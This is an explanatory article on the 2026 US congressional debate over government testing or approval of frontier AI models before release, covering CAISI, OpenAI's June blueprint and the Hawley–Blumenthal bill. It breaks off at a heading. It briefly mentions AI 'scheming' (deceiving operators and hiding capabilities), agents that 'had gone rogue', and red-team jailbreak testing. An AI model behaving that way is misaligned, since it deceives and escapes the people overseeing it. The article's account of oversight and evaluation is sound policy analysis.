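# Government approval or government testing before release: the 2026 debate in the US Congress over frontier AI models

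## What approval, testing and funding mean, and who tests models now

In 2026 the US Congress debated what the federal government should do before an AI company releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Bills define these models by the computing power used to train them, by what they can do, or by the developer's revenue. In June Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked Congress to fund more testing of such models at the Department of Commerce, but not to require government approval before release. Campaigners, rival companies and members of both parties favored other approaches, some much stricter, and lawmakers were still introducing bills late in the year.

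The debate over government approval or testing involves at least four possible arrangements, and several of the proposals fall between the extremes.

### From voluntary testing to approval

An evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and how well its safeguards work. The rules governing the test determine whether the findings affect the model's release.

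Voluntary testing is the mildest arrangement. A developer agrees to let the government test a model, can decline the next time, and releases the model when it likes. The United States currently uses this system. Developers sign agreements with a testing center in the Commerce Department, and an executive order of 2 June 2026 invites them to give the government access up to 30 days before release.

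Under mandatory evaluation without a veto, a developer must by law submit its model for testing but may release it whatever the testers find. OpenAI opposes government approval, but its June 2026 proposal would make testing mandatory in this way.

Blocking power is legal authority to stop, delay or withdraw a particular model. Officials would never use it on most models. An official has to identify a dangerous model and act against it, and may legally have to persuade a court first.

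Approval, also known as licensing, reverses that burden by barring developers from releasing a model until a government body agrees. If officials do nothing, a developer can release the model under a blocking power but not under an approval rule.

Suppose a developer gives testers access to a new model on day 0 and plans to release it on day 30. The testers finish on day 40 and report a serious cyber risk that nobody has fixed.

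| Regime | Day 30 | Day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The developer releases the model. It could have skipped the test altogether. | The developer alone decides whether to fix, restrict or withdraw the model. |
| Mandatory evaluation without a veto | The developer releases the model, having submitted it as the law requires. | The government knows of the risk but cannot order the developer to do anything about it. |
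| Blocking power | The developer releases the model, unless an official already has grounds to step in. | An official can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. |
| Approval | The model stays unreleased. | The approving body can refuse until the developer fixes the flaw. |

The ten days between release and report matter because some releases can't be undone. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone to run a copy), an order to withdraw it on day 40 does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Lawmakers who dislike approval can narrow the gap by giving the testers a deadline or the developer a waiting period. But an open-ended waiting period that lasts until the testers finish works much like approval while it runs. Conversely, if an approval law treats thirty days without a government decision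 as approval, the example model is still released on day 30.

For this reason, the name of a regime is a poor guide to its effect. Assessing each proposal requires knowing who must submit a model, who tests it, how long the testing takes, who can stop a release, and who pays.

### The center in the Commerce Department

The main federal tester is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. CAISI was founded as the U.S. AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. On 29 August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's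 major new models before and after public release, do joint research with the companies and suggest safety improvements. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, and the announcement mentions no power to block a model's release.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI and gave it its present role. FedScoop interpreted the removal of "safety" from the name as a shift toward rapid AI development, but found the institute's main job largely unchanged. The center stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month, and became industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems.

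On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) identifies these as the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Five large developers therefore now give the center access voluntarily. NIST expects the testing to lead to "voluntary product improvements."

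The center's mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but also to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That second task makes the center an odd, though not impossible, candidate for regulator.

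In November 2026 the center had no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. One director had lasted only days in April, the next had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political staff could soften or bury findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the center prominence and money. On 30 September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page listed six teams, all with notices that they were not hiring.

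The extra letter in those titles comes from President Trump's order of 29 September, which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the change left existing legal definitions alone for the time being. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The spring and summer proposals predate the change and use the older name.

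### How an evaluation works

CAISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a good example of the routine. OpenAI described the test on 23 April 2026 in the model's system card, the document of test results that a developer publishes alongside a model.

The process began when OpenAI gave CAISI access to two checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. One was representative of the version OpenAI meant to launch, and the other refused fewer requests. Testers want the second kind because a model's refusal to help with an attack tells them something about its safeguards but not what it could do for a person who got past them. NIST confirms that developers frequently give CAISI such models.

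The tests covered biology and cybersecurity. For biology, CAISI and other government partners used hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security to examine whether the model could give technical help to experts. For cybersecurity, they ran fixed tests with scores: a benchmark for discovering software vulnerabilities, and "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Specialists also worked with the model by hand on tasks such as choosing targets and exploiting flaws. They started with the launch version and, when it refused a request, switched to the less restricted one.

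CAISI saw no broad increase in dangerous biological capability in GPT-5.5 compared with a version of the earlier GPT-5 with its refusals removed. GPT-5.5 beat previous GPT models on the scored cyber tests, but the specialists noticed only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI coding model.

Other outside testers were more impressed by the same model, GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had never completed it. The institute judged that this might indicate an ability to attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help, once inside, but cautioned that the simulation lacked many of the defenses found in real networks. Irregular, a private security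 laboratory, measured an average success rate of 26% for GPT-5.5 on its long attack scenarios, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4.

These results do not contradict CAISI's, since the tasks and the earlier models used for comparison were partly different. But they show a difficulty in drafting a law that makes release depend on an evaluation, because someone has to decide in advance which tests count, what the model is compared with, and how large a gain is too large.

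OpenAI itself assessed GPT-5.5 under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. It rated the model "High" for cybersecurity but short of "Critical", a level it reserves for models that can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. It then added safeguards and released the model. OpenAI's account of CAISI's work on GPT-5.5 lists no fixes.

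In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped the center understand how the system was built, and the center later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the center's work led to security improvements at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

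That was a quick success for voluntary testing. But CAISI found the flaws after the release, so the testers would have missed them if a rule had ended their involvement on launch day. The British institute's work with OpenAI in the same months also supports continued testing. From May through the launch of GPT-5 in August, the institute's staff attacked prototype safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the staff attacked again. The two teams met roughly every week, and the institute filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI concluded that continuing work of this kind can be worth more than a single evaluation before launch.

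Tests have no standard length. SecureBio, a nonprofit, assessed GPT-5.5's biological abilities from 2 to 9 April, two weeks before the system card appeared. The versions it tested differed slightly from the one OpenAI deployed, and SecureBio planned to run its tests again. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, seven days after its launch and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. That assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only a selection of cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. A week is enough for a first look at one kind of risk, but we can't infer much from these two cases about how long a full evaluation would take if a developer's right to sell the model depended on it.

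The Kimi K3 assessment is also far more informative than the few sentences on CAISI in OpenAI's system card, because it gives scores and methods. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in. The public has had little information of this kind about American models lately. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had ceased. CAISI's list of publications at NIST includes guidance on evaluation methods and, since April 2026, assessments of four named models,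 all of them Chinese, so the Associated Press was too broad in writing that the center "has stopped publishing its research."

The Associated Press story contrasts this with car testing. Federal researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national safety standards. The public mostly learns what the government found about an American frontier model from the company that made it, if the company chooses to share the findings.

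### Why the question became urgent in spring 2026

Voluntary testing had run for more than a year and a half with little argument in Congress about replacing it. Then, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, in a program named Project Glasswing, so that the software industry would have time to prepare. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reported that day that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

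Six weeks later, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects that much other software depends on. The model reported 6,202 apparent flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as severe as the model had rated them.

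Repair was much slower than discovery. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to the volunteers and companies who maintain open-source code, 75 had been patched. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The low number was partly due to timing, because the usual 90-day period before disclosure had barely begun. Still, the backlog is the practical case for delaying a model's release, because an attacker with a similar model could find and exploit the same flaws before they are patched.

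Anthropic had decided on its own to hold the model back. No law required it to, and no official could have stopped a general release. This could be evidence that a responsible company will restrain itself, or a warning that the next company may not. Anthropic leaned toward the second view. It wrote that no developer, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models, and that other companies would soon build models as capable. It intended to release models of this class once it had better safeguards.

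The forecast about other companies proved largely accurate. In April no model had completed the British institute's 32-step network attack in more than three out of ten attempts. By late July, as NIST reported, the best models completed it in six or seven, and four models that had completed it were already publicly available. Kimi K3 had completed it once in ten attempts, and its weights were about to be released for anyone to download.

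The federal government responded within a month of the Mythos announcement. On 4 May reports appeared that the White House was considering "pre-clearance" of new models, which would amount to approval. Axios noted that the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed the next day. The executive order of 2 June provided for a voluntary review instead. The detailed framework for that review was finished in August but was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Congress would have to act to make testing or approval compulsory.

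### How Congress pays for things and passes them

A few congressional terms recur in the bills. An authorization is a law that sets up a program and suggests how much to spend on it. An appropriation is a law that provides the money. Without one, a testing center can exist in law but have no money to operate, whatever budget its authorization suggests. A discussion draft is bill text that lawmakers publish for comment before formally introducing it. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, and some members of Congress offered federal rules for AI developers in exchange for it.

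## OpenAI's proposal of June 2026: compulsory testing without a government veto

Sam Altman came to Washington on 3 June 2026, the day after President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary review. *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*, a Reuters story by Rozen, cites an OpenAI statement that Altman would argue against requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model. He would also ask Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for AI testing. OpenAI wanted the department to hire scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

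In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page blueprint dated 2 June, OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory evaluation without a government veto. The company posted the blueprint on the day of the visit, but the Reuters story doesn't mention this request.

### The visit and how the press described it

Altman met administration officials at the White House, as well as House Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Shape AI Collaborations in Washington Meetings*. Semafor reported that he also met Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, Senator Bernie Sanders and House Democrats who work on AI policy. The meeting with Sanders was about public ownership of AI, as Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*. Sanders wanted a one-time 50% tax on the stock of big AI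 companies to finance a public wealth fund.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome. It was preparing to file confidentially for a stock market listing, and Rozen noted that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed new models or forced changes to them.

The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* correctly described the pitch as seeking "capacity to evaluate models rather than authority to block them," but wrongly presented the visit as an argument for keeping the government's review voluntary. OpenAI's blueprint calls for "more than voluntary commitments", and Altman told Semafor that lawmakers could reconcile Trump's order with OpenAI's recommendations, which Semafor said included mandatory review. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) correctly described the plan as a middle ground.

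Altman's public remarks may have added to the confusion. While OpenAI was asking for something stricter, he wrote on X that the voluntary order "gets the balance right", according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026) quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, telling reporters about collaboration between the government and AI companies, "We think we're going to need to even do more as we go forward."

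OpenAI also disagreed with the White House about who should lead the testing. The order gave that role to the National Security Agency, but OpenAI wanted CAISI to have it. Lehane complained that companies could not yet tell how capable a model had to be before the government would want to review it.

### What the blueprint would require

OpenAI wants Congress to build up CAISI first, then require the most capable frontier models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. The requirement would apply only once the center had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity." OpenAI does not define sufficient capacity or name anyone to certify that CAISI has reached it. On CAISI's present budget, the requirement might not take effect for years, and it never would if Congress never funded the center properly.

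OpenAI also does not say which models count as the most capable. It wants a narrow rule with clear thresholds for when an updated model needs another evaluation, because companies update their models constantly and would otherwise be in testing all the time. Congress or CAISI would have to set the numbers.

The evaluation would cover what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how risky the system is as people will use it. CAISI would then recommend fixes. OpenAI writes that CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments." The developer would decide whether to release the model but would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them.

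CAISI would work to a deadline set in law, but OpenAI does not specify how many days that would be. If CAISI missed the deadline, for lack of staff, hardware or any other reason, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers could also show the model to outside testers before or during the government's review.

Tests tied to public release would miss models that a company keeps for its own use, and OpenAI acknowledges that such tests may not give the government enough visibility. It therefore proposes periodic technical assessments by outside organizations that CAISI has certified. The assessors would examine powerful models running inside the company, the security of its systems, and its progress toward recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of AI. They would report to CAISI, which would advise policymakers. Separately, an independent auditor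 would check each year whether a large developer was following its safety rules. The assessors and the auditor would also have no power to halt a model's development or release.

### The example model with a 30-day and a 45-day deadline

The missing number of days matters a lot. In the running example, the developer plans to release the model on day 30, but the testers don't report a serious cyber risk until day 40.

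| | 30-day deadline | 45-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | CAISI has run out of time. The developer releases the model without penalty. | The developer has to wait, because CAISI has neither finished nor missed its deadline. |
| Day 40 | CAISI reports the risk. The model has been public for ten days. | CAISI reports the risk before release. The developer can still release the model that day without fixing it. |

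With the longer deadline, the plan is stricter than the simplest form of mandatory evaluation. The developer loses ten days but learns of the flaw before anyone else has a copy of the model. It might well choose to fix the flaw then, as OpenAI did within a day when CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent. With the shorter deadline, the same testing produces a warning too late to affect the release.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews the blueprint provision by provision. Khan objects that the regime "binds least when capacity is thinnest", since an overloaded CAISI misses more deadlines and each missed deadline leaves a developer free to release its model. Khan would give CAISI either enough money to keep up or a time-limited extension when it runs late. With a 15-day extension, the 30-day deadline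 would have the same effect on the example model as the 45-day deadline. An automatic extension is therefore just a longer deadline. The rule would be different in kind if CAISI had to justify the extension, for instance by citing a worrying early result.

The duty to publish is also a problem when a cyber risk hasn't been fixed, because a detailed public account could help attackers and customers would learn little from a vague one. OpenAI would let companies redact their general transparency reports to protect security and trade secrets, but doesn't say whether they could also redact CAISI's findings, or whether they must publish before the release. Khan warns that the grounds for redaction are broad enough to cover almost anything, and suggests that companies file a complete, confidential version of their reports with a regulator.

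### When a test finds serious danger

The journalist Shakeel Hashim observed that OpenAI leaves it unclear what should happen if CAISI concludes that nobody should release a model at all. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his comment in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

The blueprint partly answers this through the duties it would place on companies. They would have to "implement appropriate safeguards" and explain why the remaining risks were under control, and they would face "enforceable consequences" if they failed in their safety obligations. A regulator could argue that a company which ignored CAISI's warning had broken the first of these duties. But OpenAI doesn't say who would decide which safeguards are appropriate or whether CAISI's opinion would carry any legal weight. It also doesn't specify the penalty. A rich company might pay a fine and carry on, but if a court could order the company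 to withdraw the model, the plan would contain a blocking power after all.

Developers would also remain liable for severe harm, with no blanket protection from lawsuits. A written government warning would presumably help anyone who sued. Khan calls the liability provision the least developed part of the plan because OpenAI does not specify the standard of care, who could sue, or whether a company could defend itself by showing it had followed the rules.

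Khan concludes that "mandatory" here comes close to meaning "advisory". Khan thinks publicity before a release and liability after it are workable for most risks but weakest against catastrophes, since a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. Khan accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and its release, but this leaves the system with no way to block a release. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made a similar point to CSO Online, calling the plan "an evidence-producing regime rather than an accountability-producing one."

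The plan's defenders worried more about the government having too much power over releases. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, called the blueprint reasonable. Ball argued that the way to keep testing from turning into licensing is to have a civilian agency do it, mostly in unclassified form. The secrecy of Trump's process, in Ball's view, could let testing become a permit system that nobody had voted for. The argument has some force, because a company can dispute a published finding more easily than a classified one. But OpenAI's plan only partly fits Ball's description, because it also asks for classified computers and intelligence data for CAISI, and some of the most serious findings would probably rest on those.

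Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the document exceeded expectations "a lot" and found it hard to object to an evaluation with a time limit and no automatic veto. If a test came back "flashing red", Mowshowitz expected the national security agencies and the White House to act with or without legal authority, and the major companies to respond without being ordered to.

Events soon gave this prediction some support. Fortune (2026) reported that in the weeks before 9 July, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners under pressure from the administration, then opened them to the public after saying that government leaders had given it the go-ahead. So officials could delay a release without a formal veto, at least when the developer was a large American company that wanted good relations with the White House.

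Informal pressure is also a poor substitute for a rule under OpenAI's own principles. OpenAI writes that frontier AI safety should rest on public accountability, independent oversight and the rule of law. An official who pressures a developer in private needs no published standard, faces no deadline and gives the developer no decision to appeal. Congress could pass the blueprint as written, including its explicit refusal of a veto, and still leave the hardest cases to private pressure.

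### Building a tester that can keep up

If CAISI misses its testing deadline, the model can be released, so the value of the compulsory test depends on how fast CAISI can work. OpenAI asks Congress to make the center permanent by law and to appropriate "sufficient funding", without naming a sum. The director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. National security and science agencies would lend CAISI staff and share data on cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear threats.

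For hiring, OpenAI points to CHIPS for America, the Commerce Department program that supports domestic semiconductor manufacturing, which has special authority to recruit technical staff quickly and pay them competitively. Industry researchers could also work in government temporarily. Khan thinks such powers would speed up hiring but not close the pay gap with AI companies. A center staffed from the companies it tests would also need conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods, which the blueprint does not include.

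CAISI would get access to classified computing systems able to run frontier models, whether its own, another agency's or a commercial provider's. Khan expects a shortage of experts and secure facilities rather than computing power, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. Khan expects this shortage even if CAISI's budget grows tenfold to roughly $100 million a year, the amount Khan sees implied in the draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Staff would also need clearances, and agencies would need channels for sharing secret data with CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. Khan says neither arrangement exists in usable form.

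No accepted method exists for measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement or the risk that people lose control of an AI system, two of the dangers that OpenAI most wants CAISI to track. CAISI would develop its methods with the companies, partly from measurements they supply. Khan regards this as the plan's most lasting source of industry influence, because whoever sets the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. Some industry involvement is unavoidable because the expertise is inside the companies, but Khan proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts validate them, and keep the final say. Khan also questions whether the country needs a new industry of certified private assessors when only about five developers are at the frontier. Government testers might be quicker to set up, and the companies would not be paying them.

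OpenAI would also use the government's buying power. Federal agencies would stop running frontier systems on government devices unless the systems had "undergone a recognized safety evaluation", and they would stop buying products built on unevaluated models for sensitive settings. OpenAI's wording does not require a system to pass the evaluation, although CSO Online described the restrictions as applying to systems that have not "passed" one. The example model would therefore qualify for government use once CAISI finished evaluating it on day 40, even though its serious cyber risk had not been fixed.

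If CAISI missed its deadline, the purchasing rule would still give the developer a reason to help it finish. From day 30 the developer could sell the model to the public, but not to federal agencies unless another recognized evaluator had tested it. Khan considers the rule one of the more enforceable parts of the plan, since the government controls its own purchases. But the rule could also reduce the government's choice to a few established companies. Gogia raised the same concern about the whole framework, since the largest developers would help write the thresholds and audit templates that smaller ones would have to meet.

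### State rules first, then preemption

OpenAI calls its approach to state law "reverse federalism." States have tried out rules for frontier AI, and OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the common core of those rules nationwide and override state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks." OpenAI draws its list of duties for developers from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The duties include publishing safety plans, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and securing unreleased model weights. States could still legislate on matters such as children's safety and data centers' electricity use.

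The offer of federal rules in return was a response to an earlier defeat. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to ban state AI regulation through a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision (Roll Call, 2025). Semafor called OpenAI's willingness to build on state laws a notable departure from past Republican attempts.

Even sympathetic readers distrusted the plan to preempt state laws. Mowshowitz would consider such a deal but feared that Congress would water down state laws that were already weak compromises, and that federal officials would then enforce the result selectively or not at all. Fines of a million dollars would mean little to frontier AI companies, and Mowshowitz doubted that even billion-dollar fines would be enough on their own. Mowshowitz would accept overriding state rules on audits or transparency if federal law had equivalent rules, but thought it much more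 dangerous to override everything to do with frontier risk, because the states could no longer act on the most serious problems and Congress might never return to them. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, an advocate of state AI safety laws, also liked much of the blueprint but was extremely wary of preemption.

Khan objects to the timing. Congress can override state law on the day a bill takes effect, but CAISI would need years to develop its methods, staff and certified assessors. California's law is already in force, with its own definitions and penalties. If preemption came first, the country would lose working rules before their replacement was ready.

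OpenAI writes that preemption should follow once the "comprehensive federal framework" is "in place", which could mean either enacted or in operation. Only the second reading would largely answer Khan's objection. The difference matters because the testing requirement would not take effect until CAISI is ready. A bill could remove the ambiguity by leaving state laws in force until the compulsory evaluations begin.

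### From licensing in 2023 to testing in 2026

Altman had asked Congress for the kind of regime he later opposed when he testified on 16 May 2023 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal opened the hearing by suggesting that AI companies should have to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. OpenAI's position three years later was close to Blumenthal's suggestion.

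Altman's own proposal that day was much stricter. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make, Altman began with a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as transcribed in Hygonews' *Samuel Altman, CEO, OpenAI (ChatGPT) on AI regulations, Senate Hearing*. The agency could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", as The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) quotes him. He also wanted tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. The 2026 blueprint keeps the tests and audits but drops the license and the requirement that a model pass the tests before release.

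Altman's position had changed by 8 May 2025, when he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarizes him as saying it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. A summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* uses the same word about requiring government approval. The 2026 blueprint is consistent with opposing government approval, but it would be a reversal if Altman had opposed any compulsory vetting.

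Altman's other answers in 2025 were less favorable to federal involvement than the blueprint. When senators asked whether NIST, CAISI's parent agency, should set standards for AI, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He later said he favored "sensible regulation that does not slow us down." A year later OpenAI wanted a permanent center that would set standards and test every leading model. The blueprint keeps his condition that regulation not slow the company down by giving CAISI a deadline and allowing release if CAISI misses it.

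Mowshowitz guessed in 2025 that Altman was mostly representing his business and fitting in with the mood in Washington. The same motives may partly explain his position in 2026, since the mood had changed again after Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April. OpenAI kept moving toward supporting regulation after June. On 29 July, after two of the company's agents had gone rogue, Altman said he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026).

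### How lawmakers responded in June

The Next Web reported that Johnson told CNBC he had a "very good, productive meeting" with Altman, and that they discussed a "light touch" framework to "prevent some of the harms that could come from it". A "light touch" framework could mean OpenAI's plan or a purely voluntary system.

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was about to publish the draft bill with Obernolte, a California Republican, and wanted Congress to move quickly. She told Semafor that if Congress failed to act, it would "give the power to set the rules to a couple of powerful private companies." Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the party's House leadership, agreed that Trump's order was not enough and that the country needed federal legislation. "The American people are just asking for reasonable guardrails," he said, adding that states would have to provide them until Congress did,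 a position that is hard to reconcile with preempting state laws early.

Others doubted that Congress would pass anything in 2026. When Semafor asked Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, whether it could, she answered, "It's June." Only a few weeks of serious legislating remained before the November midterm elections, and many Democrats preferred to wait for a result that might give them control. Cantwell also suggested that the executive order had made a deal harder, saying that before it "we were willing to talk." Caleb Max, head of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, an industry group, thought a bill could still pass if Trump endorsed it and pushed for it, but that failure was becoming more likely every day.

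OpenAI also faced opposition from Republicans who distrusted the AI industry. Semafor included Hawley in this group and described its members as reluctant to give AI companies anything that looked like a victory. They were unlikely to support a plan that OpenAI had written and that explicitly promised the government would never block a release.

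## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: no release without federal evaluation

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on 29 September 2025, before OpenAI presented its blueprint. In June 2026 it was the main bill before Congress that made a model's release depend on a federal program. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, would require developers of the largest models to take part in an evaluation program at the Department of Energy. A developer that did not take part could not lawfully release its model.

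In September 2023, four months after Altman proposed a licensing agency at their hearing, the two senators published a short framework for an AI law. An independent oversight body would have licensed companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To qualify, a company would have had to manage its risks, test its models before deployment and report incidents. The 2025 bill drops the licenses and has the government do the testing instead of the developers.

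### The Energy Department's program

The energy secretary would have 90 days after enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Its staff would collect data on how likely each model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The definition covers loss of control over an AI system, the risk that foreign adversaries or terrorists turn it into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and harm to civil liberties, economic competition and "healthy labor markets". It also covers "scheming", meaning that a system deceives the people who run it, for instance by hiding what it can do.

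Some of these risks are much easier to test for than others. Testers can measure whether a model breaks into a practice network, but no laboratory test shows whether it will erode the labor market. The definition of loss of control also covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which chatbots often do in harmless ways. Terms this broad are tolerable as research topics but would be unworkable as a standard for release, and the bill does not use them as one.

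The testers would attack each model with methods at least as strong as real-world jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Outside organizations would make their own assessments where feasible. The program would give each participating developer a formal report on the risks and safety measures, and would recommend ways to contain the risks.

The testing would be classified, and the bill does not require anyone to publish the results. Congress would be better informed, but the public might learn very little. This fits poorly with Senator Hawley's promise, in his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), that "Congress and the American people can be better informed about potential risks".

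CAISI has no role in the bill, although it had been testing models by agreement for about a year when the bill was introduced. The Energy Department, which would run the program instead, is a reasonable alternative because its national laboratories have classified computers and experts on nuclear weapons. But Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, notes that the bill contains no new funding. The department would have to open the program within three months and pay for it out of existing budgets.

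### Which models, and what their developers hand over

The bill applies to models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A computing cluster performing 10^20 operations per second would reach that number in about twelve days.

A threshold of this kind is easy to check but doesn't measure what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which would be about as hard as passing another law.

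A covered developer is anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a model for commerce, including by taking steps to start a training run. Each developer would have to participate in the program and, on request, give the secretary the materials needed to carry it out. These may include the model's code, training data and weights, the software through which people use it, and detailed information about its training and design.

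With a model's weights, the department could run its own copy and alter it, for example by training away its refusals, without depending on the company for access. But the weights are also what a thief would most want, and the bill has no rules on how the department must store them or protect trade secrets. Developers might reasonably worry more about the security of what they hand over than about the tests.

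### The ban and the fine

The bill would bar anyone from deploying a covered model without complying with those two duties. Deployment means selling, releasing or otherwise providing access to a model outside the developer's custody, and the definition explicitly includes open-source releases.

The fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation, and the bill sets no maximum. The same fine applies to a developer that refuses to participate or withholds materials, even if it has released nothing. The developer in the running example would owe at least $40 million if it refused a request on day 0 and was still refusing on day 40.

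The enforcement section is severe but only a few lines long. It does not name an official who would certify that a developer has complied, or explain how a company could contest a fine.

### Participation without a pass mark

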